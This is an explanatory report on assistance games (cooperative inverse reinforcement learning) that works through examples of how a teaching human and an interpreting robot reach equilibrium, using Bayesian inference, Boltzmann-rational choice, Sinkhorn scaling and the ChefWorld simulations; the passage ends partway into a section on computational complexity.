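# Computing the equilibrium between a human who teaches and a robot that interprets

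## Assistance games and their two players

An assistance game is a mathematical model in which a person and a robot work toward the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The robot has to infer the goal from what she does. Since she knows the robot is learning from her, she may choose actions that make the goal easier to infer, and a robot that expects this may learn more from each action. The model comes from research on robotics and AI safety, where a recurring problem is that people can't write down everything they want from a machine.

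*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives an example small enough to work through by hand. A robot watches a woman walk somewhere. It knows that the pavement is always fine to walk on, but not whether the grass is. If she cuts across the grass, the robot learns that the grass is fine too. If she stays on the pavement, the grass may be off limits, or she may simply have gone that way. How much the robot should conclude depends on whether she was just getting somewhere or showing it where it may go.

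### What the game consists of

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition that most later work uses. Their name for the game was cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, or CIRL; "assistance game" is the more common name now. The game has these parts:

- a set S of states of the world
- two sets of actions, Aᴴ for the human and Aᴿ for the robot
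- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions
- a set Θ of possible goals, of which one, θ, is the true goal for the whole game
- a reward function r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), a number that both players receive at each step
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ), the probability of each combination of starting state and goal
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

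The starting state and the goal θ are drawn at random from the prior P₀. Only the human sees θ, but both players know the prior and see the state and each other's actions. The robot can't infer the goal from the score, because its choices may depend only on past states and actions.

Papers differ on the order in which the players move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have both players act at the same time. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), the human moves first at every step and the robot responds. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler round, in which the human sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only her action and responds, and both receive the reward.

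A goal can be much more complex than a yes-or-no answer about grass. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built an assistant for the block-building game Minecraft, where θ is the complete plan of a house and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too high, the player breaks a single block, and the assistant infers the right height and removes the other blocks above it.

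The reward function has no term for teaching or learning. The human has a reason to teach, and the robot has a reason to learn, only because a better-informed robot earns more reward for both of them.

To turn the grass case into a full game, suppose that the robot also crosses after watching the woman, and that the grass is a shortcut for it. The shortcut earns 1 if the grass is open and −1 if it is off limits, while the pavement earns 0. The woman's walk is equally quick either way and earns 0, unless she steps on forbidden grass, which earns −1. Before she moves, the grass is equally likely to be open or off limits.

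### From an action to a belief

The robot's belief is a probability distribution over the possible goals. Bayes' rule tells it how to revise that belief after an action:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × probability of the action if θ were the goal

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to"; dividing by the total makes the new beliefs add up to 1.

Suppose the robot starts with a belief of ½ that the grass is open. When the grass is open, the woman is indifferent between routes and takes the pavement half the time. When it is off limits, she always takes the pavement. If the robot sees her on the pavement, "open" gets weight ½ × ½ = ¼ and "off limits" gets ½ × 1 = ½, so its belief that the grass is open falls to ¼ / (¼ + ½) = ⅓. If she had walked on the grass, that belief would have risen to 1.

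The arithmetic is trivial, but it needs the probability of her action under each goal, which has to come from an assumed model of how she behaves. A different model would give a different belief after the same walk. Most of the difficulty in assistance games starts with having to assume such a model.

### Policies, best responses and imperfect people

A policy is a rule that says what a player does in each situation. The human's policy πᴴ may depend on the goal. The robot's policy πᴿ may depend only on what the robot has seen, and a pair of policies has an expected score:

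J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aᴴₜ, aᴿₜ; θ) ]

J is the average, over goals and chance events, of the discounted sum of rewards. The optimal policy pair is the one with the highest J. A best response is the policy for one player that gives the highest J when the other player's policy is held fixed. In the grass game, a robot with belief 1/3 expects a reward of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3 from the shortcut, so its best response to a woman on the pavement is to stay on the pavement too.

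Real people don't always take the best action, and a robot that assumed they did could be thrown badly by one slip. The usual repair is to treat the human as Boltzmann-rational, which means that she picks better actions more often without always picking the best:

P(a | θ) = exp(β Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′; θ))

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of action a under goal θ, the total reward she can expect after taking it. The sum runs over all her available actions a′, and β measures how reliably she chooses well. If she has two actions and one is worth a point more than the other, she picks the better one 50% of the time at β = 0, 73% at β = 1 and more than 99% at β = 5.

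β also sets how much the robot learns from her. With β = 1 she would stray onto forbidden grass about a quarter of the time, so seeing her on the pavement lowers the belief that the grass is open only to 0.41. With β = 5 it falls to 0.335, close to the 1/3 of the error-free case. With β = 0 her walk carries no information and the belief stays where it was.

*LESS is More* (2020) traces the formula to an axiom from mathematical psychology, R. Duncan Luce's axiom of choice, which says that people choose options in proportion to their desirability. If desirability grows exponentially with reward, the Boltzmann formula follows. The axiom also implies that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available, and this can mislead a robot. If the robot counts three nearly identical lines along the pavement as three separate actions, a walker with no preference will seem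 to favour the pavement three to one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this in their block-building example by treating placements that differ only by a shift or a turn as one action.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) lists several justifications for the Boltzmann model but argues that inferring what people value will take richer models of people's limits. Even so, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes the Boltzmann model as the standard model of human choice when developers train AI systems on people's preferences, usually with a single fixed β for the overall noise.

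### Inferring a goal from someone acting alone

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is older than assistance games. It looks for a reward function that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning looks for good behaviour given a reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal; later versions allow for Boltzmann noise. Ng and Russell also pointed out that the problem is ambiguous because many reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any behaviour optimal.

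Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw two problems with using IRL to build a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee and copies her reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximise *her* reward instead. The more fundamental problem is that IRL assumes she acts efficiently, as if nobody were learning from her, which excludes deliberate teaching. Making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone how to make it. A good teacher would also point out where the spare coffee is and show what to do if someone leaves the pot on the hot plate.

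In an assistance game, IRL gives the robot's best response to a human who ignores the robot. But the human may do better by taking the robot into account.

### Four characters

To keep track of who assumes what about whom, it helps to name two kinds of human and two kinds of robot.

The literal human, H0, pursues her goal as if no robot were learning from her. In the grass game, she takes either route when the grass is open and the pavement when it isn't. The literal robot, R0, is the IRL robot and the best response to H0. It takes the shortcut after seeing her on the grass. After seeing her on the pavement, it assigns probability 1/3 to the grass being open and stays off. Together they earn 1/4 on average, because the robot collects its point only when the grass is open and she happens to walk on it.

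The pedagogic human, H1, considers what R0 will conclude. When the grass is open, she always walks on it. She loses nothing by doing this, and the robot then takes the shortcut every time, so the average doubles to 1/2. No pair of policies can do better, because there is nothing to gain when the grass is off limits.

The pragmatic robot, R1, is the best response to H1. It assumes that the human is teaching and would have used the grass if it were open. Because of this assumption alone, R1's belief that the grass is open drops to 0 when it sees her on the pavement, while R0's drops only to 1/3. At these stakes, both robots then stay on the pavement.

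H1 can be an imperfect teacher. Milli and Dragan require only that she do at least as well with R0 as H0 would, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac model her choices as Boltzmann-noisy.

The papers number these characters differently. "R1" is the pragmatic robot in one paper and the literal robot in another, so this report uses the notation in the first column throughout.

| Symbol | Character | Takes the other player to be | Milli and Dragan | Lazarski and Fernández Fisac |
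|---|---|---|---|---|
| H0 | literal human | absent, or not learning | H0 | H0 |
| R0 | literal robot | H0 | R0 | R1 |
| H1 | pedagogic human | R0 | H1 | H2 |
| R1 | pragmatic robot | H1 | R1, "pedagogic robot" | R3 |

### Where the ideas came from

The part of the model that covers helping goes back to *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* by Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014). Their assistant sees everything a person does but not her goal, which might be the dish she wants to cook or the computer folder she is trying to reach. Her policy is fixed in the problem description, so she can't adapt to the assistant or teach it. Two years later, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues brought teaching into the model by making her a player with choices of her own.

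Cognitive scientists had already modelled teaching mathematically. *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning* (Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths, 2014) describes a teacher who favours examples that lead the learner to believe the right hypothesis, and a learner who applies Bayes' rule on the assumption that the teacher chose the examples that way. Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a game in which the teacher marks points inside or outside a hidden rectangle and the learner has to guess the rectangle. The model predicts that a teacher marking two inside points will put them in opposite corners. Eighteen students who played the teacher favoured the corners heavily, and the corners' share of their inside points, adjusted for area, was 0.87.

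The word "pragmatic" comes from linguistics, where it covers what listeners infer beyond the literal meaning of a sentence. Goodman and Frank (2016), in *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describe three faces: one with a hat and glasses, one with only glasses, and one with neither. A speaker who can mention just one feature says that her friend, one of the three, has glasses. A literal listener gives each of the two faces with glasses a probability of 1/2. A pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker with the first face in mind would probably have mentioned the hat. In the simplest version of their model, the speaker chooses each phrase in proportion to the probability that a literal listener who heard it would give the right face. The pragmatic listener then gives the face with only glasses a probability of 3/4. The walker who stays off the grass gives R1 the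 same kind of evidence, because she could have walked on it and didn't.

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, brought the teaching model into the assistance game but changed the teacher's goal. Shafto and colleagues' teacher wants the learner to hold the right belief, whereas the human in an assistance game wants the job done and teaches only as far as that helps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A mathematical theory of cooperative communication*, showed that the models of teaching, language and assistance all approximate one underlying calculation. One major difference between the models is how many rounds of "she thinks that it thinks" they carry out.

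That reasoning can continue past R1. A human could teach R1 in turn, and a further robot could expect her to. This raises the questions of what joint behaviour counts as a solution when each player allows for the other, and how much computation it takes to find one. In the grass game each player has four policies, so anyone can check all sixteen pairs on paper. With ten goals and ten actions a side, a single exchange allows 10²⁰ pairs. That is a strong practical argument for building R0, which needs only a model of a person acting alone. But a designer still needs to know the risks of building R0 for people who teach, or R1 for people who aren't trying to teach.

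## How teaching and interpretation settle in a single exchange

In the smallest assistance game, the human moves once and then the robot moves once. Even in this game, the human's best move depends on how the robot will interpret it, and how the robot should interpret it depends on what she would have done if she had a different goal.

In principle this reasoning goes on forever. Fisac and colleagues stop the regress by looking for two policies that are already consistent with each other. For a single exchange, this means a pair that meets three conditions at once:

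- The robot's belief after her action a follows from her actual policy: b(θ | a) ∝ P₀(θ) πᴴ(a | θ).
- The robot's reply πᴿ(a) is the action aᴿ with the highest expected reward under that belief, Σ b(θ | a) r(a, aᴿ; θ).
- Her policy favours actions that earn more once the robot has replied: πᴴ(a | θ) ∝ exp(β r(a, πᴿ(a); θ)).

Here r is the reward from the whole exchange. A pair that meets all three conditions is a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium. At a finite β the human makes mistakes and would earn more without them, but the robot expects them. As β grows the mistakes disappear, and the pair becomes an ordinary game-theoretic equilibrium, where neither player can raise the expected reward by changing strategy alone.

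An optimal policy pair is always an equilibrium, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give the short proof. Both players receive the same reward, so if one of them changes policy alone, the result is another pair, and no pair has a higher J than the optimal one. An equilibrium isn't always optimal, because two players can get stuck with a poor code that neither gains by abandoning alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that finding the optimal pair doesn't solve the game in practice. The optimal pair is the best the two could do if they coordinated perfectly before the human learned θ, but a real robot will meet people who haven't coordinated with it beforehand.

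The sequence H0, R0, H1, R1 is a procedure for computing policies, and whoever runs it has to stop at some point. Each best response either raises J or leaves it unchanged, but the policies may still not be in equilibrium when the procedure stops. To check, one can compute one more best response for each player and see whether anything changes.

Cognitive scientists also use a fixed point of mutual interpretation, in which the teacher's choices and the learner's beliefs match each other and reward is not considered. This fixed point can differ from an equilibrium in either of the two games below.

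### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate their theory with a human and a robot that make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Everything they make counts toward the shared total.

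The literal human earns 2(1 − θ) for making two staples, 1 for making one of each, and 2θ for making two paperclips. She therefore makes two staples when θ is below 0.5 and two paperclips when it is above. All three options tie at exactly 0.5, the only value at which she could make one of each.

The literal robot needs only the mean of its belief about θ to decide how to respond to her choice, because the reward is linear in θ. This is a special case of a theorem in the paper. If she makes two staples, θ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.5, with a mean of 1/4. A staple is then worth 3/4 on average, so 90 staples earn 67.5, 50 of each earn 50, and 90 paperclips earn 22.5. The robot therefore makes 90 staples. By the same reasoning, it makes 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips.

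If she makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ = 0.5. It then makes 50 of each, which earns 50, while 90 of either kind would earn 45. Strictly, this inference relies on an event of probability zero, but with any amount of Boltzmann noise in her choices, the mean is still 0.5 by symmetry, so the robot does the same thing.

Now suppose that she knows all this. Her choice is really between three totals:

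| She makes | The literal robot then makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| two staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| one of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| two paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Making one of each beats making two staples when 51 > 92(1 − θ), which means θ > 41/92, or about 0.446. It beats making two paperclips when θ < 51/92, or about 0.554. So she makes one of each for every θ in [41/92, 51/92], about 11% of all possible goals. The literal human did so at only one value of θ.

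When θ = 0.49, making two staples would give the human a reward of 1.02, so she gives up 0.02 by making one of each. The robot then makes 50 of each, for a reward of 50 instead of the 45.9 that 90 staples would have given. The net gain is 4.08. It shrinks toward the edges of the interval and reaches zero at θ = 41/92, where the human gives up 10/92 (about 0.11) and the robot's choice gains the same amount.

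This proves the paper's theorem that expert demonstration need not be the best response to a robot that expects expert demonstration. In symbols, br(br(πᴱ)) ≠ πᴱ, where πᴱ is the expert's policy and br is the best response. Because the robot expects expert demonstration, the human has a reason to do something else, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect this from experienced users.

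The pragmatic robot expects the human to follow her new policy. If she makes two staples, it believes that θ lies between 0 and 41/92, with a mean of 0.223 instead of the literal robot's 0.25, but it still makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, the mean is still 0.5 and the robot still makes 50 of each. Since none of the robot's replies change, the human has no reason to change her policy, and the two are in equilibrium after one round of best responses.

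The two robots hold different beliefs but act the same, because each has only three options and their means fall in the same ranges. A robot switches from making 90 staples to making 50 of each item only when its mean passes 4/9. With more finely spaced options, the shift from 0.25 to 0.223 could change what the robot makes, and she would then have to reconsider her choice.

How much does the teaching earn? For the literal pair, her items are worth 1.5 on average and the robot's 67.5, for a total of 69. In equilibrium the expected total is

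2 ∫₀^(41/92) 92(1 − θ) dθ + 51 × 10/92 ≈ 63.728 + 5.543 ≈ 69.272

If the robot knew θ, the human would go back to making whatever she valued most, which would be worth 1.5 on average. The robot would make 50 of each item whenever θ lay between 4/9 and 5/9. Across all values of θ, its output would be worth 67.778 on average, for a combined average of 69.278.

The literal pair would therefore gain about 0.278 from full knowledge of θ, and teaching achieves 98% of that gain. Part of the remaining 2% is lost because the human gives up some reward to send the signal. There are also goals between 4/9 and 41/92 for which the robot would do better to make 50 of each, but signalling this would lose the human more than the robot's better choice would gain. The improvement from teaching is only about 0.4% of the total reward. The example shows that literal behaviour is not an equilibrium, but it is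 weak evidence of how much teaching helps in practice.

This equilibrium is also the optimal pair. The robot has 27 ways to assign its three replies to her three actions, and none of the other 26 yields a higher reward, even when she responds to them perfectly. The reverse code, in which she makes two staples to ask for 90 paperclips, is also an equilibrium but a worse one.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round reaches an optimal equilibrium when the pedagogic human has a distinct best action for every goal and loses no reward by signalling. Their theorem doesn't cover the paperclip game, where signalling does reduce reward and there are infinitely many goals but only three actions. One round is still enough in that game, but they note that this isn't true in general.

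Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested the idea on a larger problem, in which a simulated human steers a robot around a grid before the robot acts alone. The robot, which learned by ordinary IRL, did better after demonstrations that roughly approximated the human's best response than after expert demonstrations, across 500 randomly drawn reward functions in each condition. In their example, the expert goes straight to the most valuable spot and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond that spot's location, while the teacher visits both valuable areas. Because the human was simulated, the result shows that teaching helps with this kind of robot, but not that people will do it.

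### The grass example by renormalising

The grass-and-pavement example can be worked through in the same way, with best responses. But Milli and Dragan also describe it with the equations of cooperative inference, which Yang, Yu and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Cooperative Inference*, developed from earlier models of human teaching. If all goals and all actions are equally likely beforehand, the equations are:

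Pᴿ(goal | action) ∝ Pᴴ(action | goal)

Pᴴ(action | goal) ∝ Pᴿ(goal | action)

The human and the robot each compute their probabilities by rescaling the other's. For each action, the robot takes the probabilities that the human would choose it under each goal and rescales them to add up to 1 across the goals. For each goal, the human takes the robot's beliefs in that goal after each action and rescales them to add up to 1 across her actions.

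The calculation starts from the literal pair, where the robot assigns probability 1/3 to the grass being open after a walk on the pavement and probability 1 after a walk on the grass.

Suppose the grass is open and she now chooses in proportion to those beliefs. The weights are 1/3 for the pavement and 1 for the grass, so she takes the pavement with probability 1/4 and the grass with probability 3/4. The next robot knows this. On seeing her on the pavement, it compares 1/4 for "open" with 1 for "off limits" and arrives at 1/5. Continuing gives:

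| Round | Human: probability of pavement when the grass is open | Robot: probability that the grass is open, after pavement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1/6 | 1/7 |
| 10 | 1/20 | 1/21 |
| 50 | 1/100 | 1/101 |

Every renormalisation turns a probability p into p/(1 + p), which raises 1/p by 1. The denominators are therefore 2, 3, 4, 5 and so on, as the human and robot take turns. The robot's belief approaches 0 but never reaches it, and takes fifty rounds to fall below 1%.

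If the human best-responds to the literal robot, teaching and interpretation settle in one round. She always takes the grass when it is open, so the pragmatic robot's belief after she takes the pavement is already 0, and another round changes nothing. In the assistance game with the shortcut, the human loses no reward by signalling and each goal has its own action, so Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's theorem applies.

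Milli and Dragan use two versions of the pedagogic human. In their drawing of the example she always walks on the open grass, but under their equations she does so three times out of four. They argue for the softer rule on the grounds that always picking the best demonstration would be unrealistic for a person. That seems right, but the choice of rule greatly affects how fast the exchange settles. Under the softer rule, the sequence approaches zero slowly because she favours the better signal only weakly. If she instead chose in proportion to the *square* of the robot's belief, the sequence would run 1/3, 1/11, 1/123, 1/15,131.

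### Sinkhorn scaling

Put the literal human's probabilities in a table, with a row for each action and a column for each goal:

| | Off limits | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Pavement | 1 | 1/2 |
| Grass | 0 | 1/2 |

The robot's step divides each row by its sum, so that the beliefs after each action add up to 1. The human's step divides each column by its sum. Alternating the two steps is called Sinkhorn scaling, a well-known procedure in matrix theory that Richard Sinkhorn and Paul Knopp analysed in 1967. Yang and colleagues noticed that cooperative inference with uniform priors is the same procedure, and work through a table with the same pattern of zeros as this one.

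The connection matters because mathematicians had already proved a good deal about when the procedure converges. A positive diagonal is a set of positive entries in a square table, with exactly one in each row and one in each column. If a table has at least one positive diagonal, the procedure converges to a limit in which every row and every column adds up to 1.

The proof uses the product of the entries on such a diagonal. This product never falls from one step to the next and can't exceed 1, so it converges. In the grass table, the only positive diagonal pairs pavement with "off limits" and grass with "open". Its product is 1/2 for the literal human, 2/3 for the literal robot, then 3/4, 4/5 and so on toward 1.

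Most real problems have different numbers of actions and goals. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto (2018) proved in *Generalizing the theory of cooperative inference* that the alternation converges for any rectangular table without an empty row or column. The human and the robot may then end up with different tables, but renormalising either table gives exactly the other. They call this a *stable pair*, which is precisely a fixed point of mutual interpretation. *Sequential Cooperative Bayesian Inference* (2020) extends the method to a series of examples, with a new scaling in each round.

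Convergence doesn't guarantee good communication. If the literal human used both surfaces equally whatever the goal, every entry would be 1/2, the table would already be in balance, and the robot would never learn anything. Yang and colleagues proved that a square table leads to perfect communication if and only if it has exactly one positive diagonal. Equivalently, its rows and columns can be reordered so that all entries on one side of the main diagonal are zero. The grass table meets this condition because the literal human never walks on forbidden grass, which gives the table its single zero.

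Number words have the same structure. If someone looks at three apples and says that two are red, the sentence is literally true even when all three are. "Three are red" rules out more cases and "one is red" rules out fewer, so the table showing which statements are true for which counts is triangular. Wang and colleagues, in their theory of cooperative communication, found that full scaling gives each number word its exact meaning, so the listener is always right. If the scaling stops after one step, the listener is right only half the time on average. By their account, full scaling is also a better match for how people understand number words.

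They classify models of cooperation by how many steps of the scaling each one runs. Shafto and colleagues' model of teaching runs to convergence, while most models of language stop after one or two steps. They also classify Fisac and colleagues' model as a one-step approximation. That is debatable because its conditions define a fixed point, even if a program that solves them might stop early.

Wang, Paranamana and Shafto attribute slow convergence to positive entries that belong to no positive diagonal. In the grass table, this is the entry for taking the pavement when the grass is open. These entries don't affect the limit, but the procedure takes infinitely many steps to shrink them to zero. Without them, the error falls by a roughly constant factor each round. They suggest finding and deleting these entries first, which solves the grass table in one step. The human then never takes the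 pavement when the grass is open, just like the best-responding human.

### What the limit inherits from the start

The fixed-point equations have many solutions. With two actions and two goals, any table with p on one diagonal and 1 − p on the other satisfies them, since its rows and columns already add up to 1. Communication is perfect at p = 1, useless at p = 1/2, and perfect but with the code reversed at p = 0. The starting table determines which solution the procedure reaches. According to Wang and colleagues, the limit is the table closest to the starting table in relative entropy, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, among all tables with the required row and column totals.

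The iteration discards much of the information in the starting table. If the literal human took the pavement nine times out of ten when the grass was open, the robot's beliefs would run 9/19, 9/37, 9/55 and still go to zero. The iteration preserves the cross ratio, which in a two-by-two table is the product of the entries on one diagonal divided by the product on the other. Rescaling a row or column multiplies both products by the same factor, so the ratio never changes. Wang, Paranamana and Shafto proved more generally that two square tables have the same limit exactly when their positive diagonals sit in the same places and have the same cross ratios.

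An advantage of carrying the recursion to its limit is that the teacher arrives at the same plan whether she thinks the robot is literal or pragmatic. This is because both robots' tables are rescaled from the same starting table and so have the same cross ratios. If she stops after one step, the two assumptions lead to different plans.

This protects only against mistakes about how deeply the partner reasons. The evidence is more mixed when the two start from different tables. The limit depends continuously on the starting table, so a small enough difference does little harm. When Wang and colleagues simulated partners with 100-by-100 tables and altered 3% of the entries in one partner's copy, full scaling held up better than a single step.

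But the differences may have to be very small. In one of the paper's examples, the teacher's three-by-three table leads to perfect communication, and the learner's copy is identical except for a 0.1 where the teacher has a zero. This lowers the learner's chance of inferring the right hypothesis from 1 to 0.41. By the same calculation, an entry of 0.001 would lower it to about 0.76. The paper also shows that favouring the best signal more sharply, which sped things up in the grass example, makes such disagreements worse. In this case, accuracy falls to zero as the preference becomes absolute.

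Zeros are also rare once people make mistakes. The Boltzmann walker with β = 5 steps on forbidden grass about 0.7% of the time. Her table has no zeros, and its cross ratio is e⁵, about 148. In the limit, both entries on each diagonal are equal, so the odds of a correct reading are the square root of the cross ratio, about 12 to 1. After a walk on the pavement, the robot's belief that the grass is open falls from 0.335 to 0.076 and stays there.

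### Teaching for its own sake and teaching for reward

Because the limiting table is symmetric, the same calculation also has the walker stepping on forbidden grass 7.6% of the time, more than ten times as often as when she started. Cooperative inference allows this because its equations include no penalty for stepping on forbidden grass. In the assistance game, she loses a point for doing so and misleads the robot, so no best-responding human would do it. The table is therefore not an equilibrium of the assistance game, even though it is a fixed point of mutual interpretation.

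The opposite problem arises in the paperclip game, where the literal pair already satisfies the equations of cooperative inference. When θ is 0.49, the literal human makes two staples and never one of each, so the robot's belief in 0.49 after one of each is zero. A human who chooses in proportion to the robot's beliefs leaves that belief at zero in every later round. The recursion stops at a total of 69, although both players could do better. The best-responding human avoids this because she considers what the robot will make if she makes one of each, and its response of 50 of each happens to suit her.

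Milli and Dragan unify the two approaches by treating both as games with a shared payoff. In cooperative inference, the payoff is how accurately the robot infers the goal, while in an assistance game it is the reward the robot then earns.

Suppose the human in the paperclip game cared only about minimizing the average squared error of the robot's estimate of θ. With three actions, she should split the range into equal thirds, making two staples below 1/3, one of each item in the middle, and two paperclips above 2/3. The robot's typical error (the square root of that average) would then be 0.096, compared with 0.122 in equilibrium. But the expected total would fall to about 68.1, which is less than the literal pair earns without teaching.

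The accurate teacher does worse because she signals distinctions the robot can't use. When θ is 0.4, the robot should make 90 staples, but her "one of each" leads it to make 50 of each. The equilibrium human gives the same signal for 0.4 and 0.1, because the robot should make staples in both cases.

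## The cost of planning the exchange over many steps

When a human and a robot work together for many steps, the robot carries its belief from each step to the next. A signal the human gives now can help at many later steps, so whether it is worth giving depends on everything the two do afterwards.

Suppose the grass in the walking example is wet, and the woman incurs a penalty of 1.5 for crossing it. The robot starts with a belief of 0.4 that the grass is open. The two make the same trip several times, she always goes first, and later rewards count in full.

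If only one trip is left, crossing open grass would lose her 1.5 and gain the robot 1, so she takes the pavement whether the grass is open or not. The robot learns nothing, and with its belief that the grass is open still at 0.4, it stays on the pavement too. If three trips are left, she can lose 1.5 once and the robot will take the shortcut three times, for a net gain of 1.5. So she crosses on the first trip if the grass is open. If she takes the pavement, the robot's belief should fall to 0.

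The same walk leaves the belief at 0.4 in one case and lowers it to 0 in the other, only because the number of trips left is different. The robot can't interpret her walk without knowing what future trips are worth to her, and that depends on how the robot will interpret her walk.

### Four equations that depend on each other

Fisac and colleagues turned this mutual dependence into a set of equations that a computer can solve. The central quantity is Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), the pair's expected total reward when the world is in state s, the robot's belief is b, the true goal is θ, and the human and robot now take actions aᴴ and aᴿ. Q doesn't have to include earlier history because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved that some optimal policy pair depends only on the current state and the robot's belief.

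In this version of the game, the human sees the robot's action before she chooses her own, since people can often tell what a robot is about to do. Each turn then involves four calculations, of which the first three adapt the equilibrium conditions for a single exchange:

1. **The human's choice.** She is Boltzmann-rational over Q: πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ)).
2. **The robot's new belief.** It applies Bayes' rule, using her choice rule as the likelihood: b′(θ) ∝ πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) b(θ).
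3. **The robot's choice.** It takes the action aᴿ with the highest expected value, averaged over goals and over what she might do: Σ b(θ) πᴴ(aᴴ | s, b, aᴿ; θ) Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ).
4. **The value of the turn.** Q is the reward now plus the discounted value of the next turn: Q(s, b, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) = r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) + γ E[Q(s′, b′, aᴴ′, aᴿ′; θ)].

The fourth equation is a Bellman equation, which defines the value of a situation in terms of the value of the situations that follow it. The primes mark the next turn, when the robot chooses aᴿ′ by the third rule and the human chooses aᴴ′ by the first.

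The human teaches because Q includes the effect of her action on the robot's belief, and the robot accounts for this when it updates that belief. She has to know the robot's belief, which is possible in principle because she sees everything the robot sees. Fisac and colleagues treat her errors in estimating it as part of the noise that β describes.

The second calculation is circular because the robot's new belief depends on the human's choice rule, which depends on Q, which depends on the new belief. An ordinary POMDP, a planning problem for one agent that can't see the whole state, avoids this because the problem description gives the probability of every observation. The agent can therefore work out how its belief will change before it knows the value of anything.

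Working backward from the last turn removes part of the difficulty. Nothing follows the last turn, so Q is the immediate reward. One turn earlier, the planner has already computed the value of each belief on the last turn, but not which belief each of the human's actions will produce, so it has to search for human choices and robot interpretations that are consistent with each other.

The dry-grass game is small enough to solve by guessing. Suppose β is 1, the robot starts with a belief of ½ that the grass is open, and it will take the shortcut if she walks on the grass and stay off it if she doesn't. When the grass is open, walking on it is worth 1 and taking the pavement is worth 0, so she walks on the grass 73% of the time. When the grass is off limits, walking on it is worth −2, because she and the robot each lose a point, and she does it only 12% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the robot's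 belief that the grass is open becomes 0.86 if she walks on the grass and 0.23 if she takes the pavement. The robot's best replies at those beliefs match the guess, so the guess is a solution.

The opposite guess is also self-consistent. If the robot takes the shortcut only after seeing her on the pavement, its beliefs are 0.59 after pavement and 0.35 after grass, which again justify its replies. That pair averages a reward of −0.13, compared with 0.25 for the sensible one. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their equations can have more than one solution and leave the choice between them to future work.

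In a longer game, the planner has to find such a solution for every state, every robot action and every belief. Beliefs vary continuously, so Fisac and colleagues used a grid of beliefs for a small example. Grids grow quickly with the number of goals. If each probability is a multiple of 0.1, a grid has 11 beliefs for two goals, 286 for four and 92,378 for ten.

### Cooking with a robot that doesn't know the recipe

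Fisac and colleagues tested the equations in ChefWorld, a simulated kitchen with spinach, tomatoes and bread. For soup, the human and robot must chop and purée the tomatoes, slice and toast the bread, and leave out the spinach. For salad, they must chop the spinach and tomatoes and toast the bread. Either player can chop and slice, but only the robot can purée or toast, so the human can't finish either dish alone. They earn a reward only if they make the dish she wants, and she can't directly tell the robot which one it is.

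In one example, the human wants soup while the robot leans towards salad. On the second turn, she waits. A teaching human who wanted salad would have preferred to add spinach, so the pragmatic robot concludes that she wants soup, and they make it. A literal robot sees the same actions but fails to work out the recipe, because it assumes that she acts as if it already knew her goal. The literal human it assumes is slightly different from H0, who ignores the robot, but neither teaches.

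With four recipes and a robot that starts with no idea which one she wants, the pairs made the right dish this often:

| Human's reliability | Literal pair | Pragmatic-pedagogic pair |
|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 24% | 29% |
| β = 2.5 | 38% | 70% |
| β = 5 | 46% | 97% |
| always picks the best action | 71% | 100% |

At β = 1 neither approach works well, as the Boltzmann formula would suggest. The right dish is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, so the values of any two actions differ by at most 1. The human therefore favours the best action over any single alternative by at most e to 1, or about 2.7 to 1, and even a robot with the right model of her gets poor evidence and poor help from her. At β = 5 the odds can reach 148 to 1. A pragmatic robot with a somewhat unreliable teacher, at β = 5, does much better than a literal robot with a human who never makes a mistake but doesn't teach.

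These figures come from simulations in which the human behaves as the robot expects, so they measure how much the pair can gain from teaching when the robot's model of the human is right. ChefWorld is also tiny, and it is harder to determine how the required computation grows with the size of the game.

### From two planners to one

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time or memory needed in the worst case grows with the length of the problem's description. Assistance games are a special case of decentralised POMDPs, or Dec-POMDPs. In a Dec-POMDP, two or more players share a reward but see different things, and each player has to act on its own observations.

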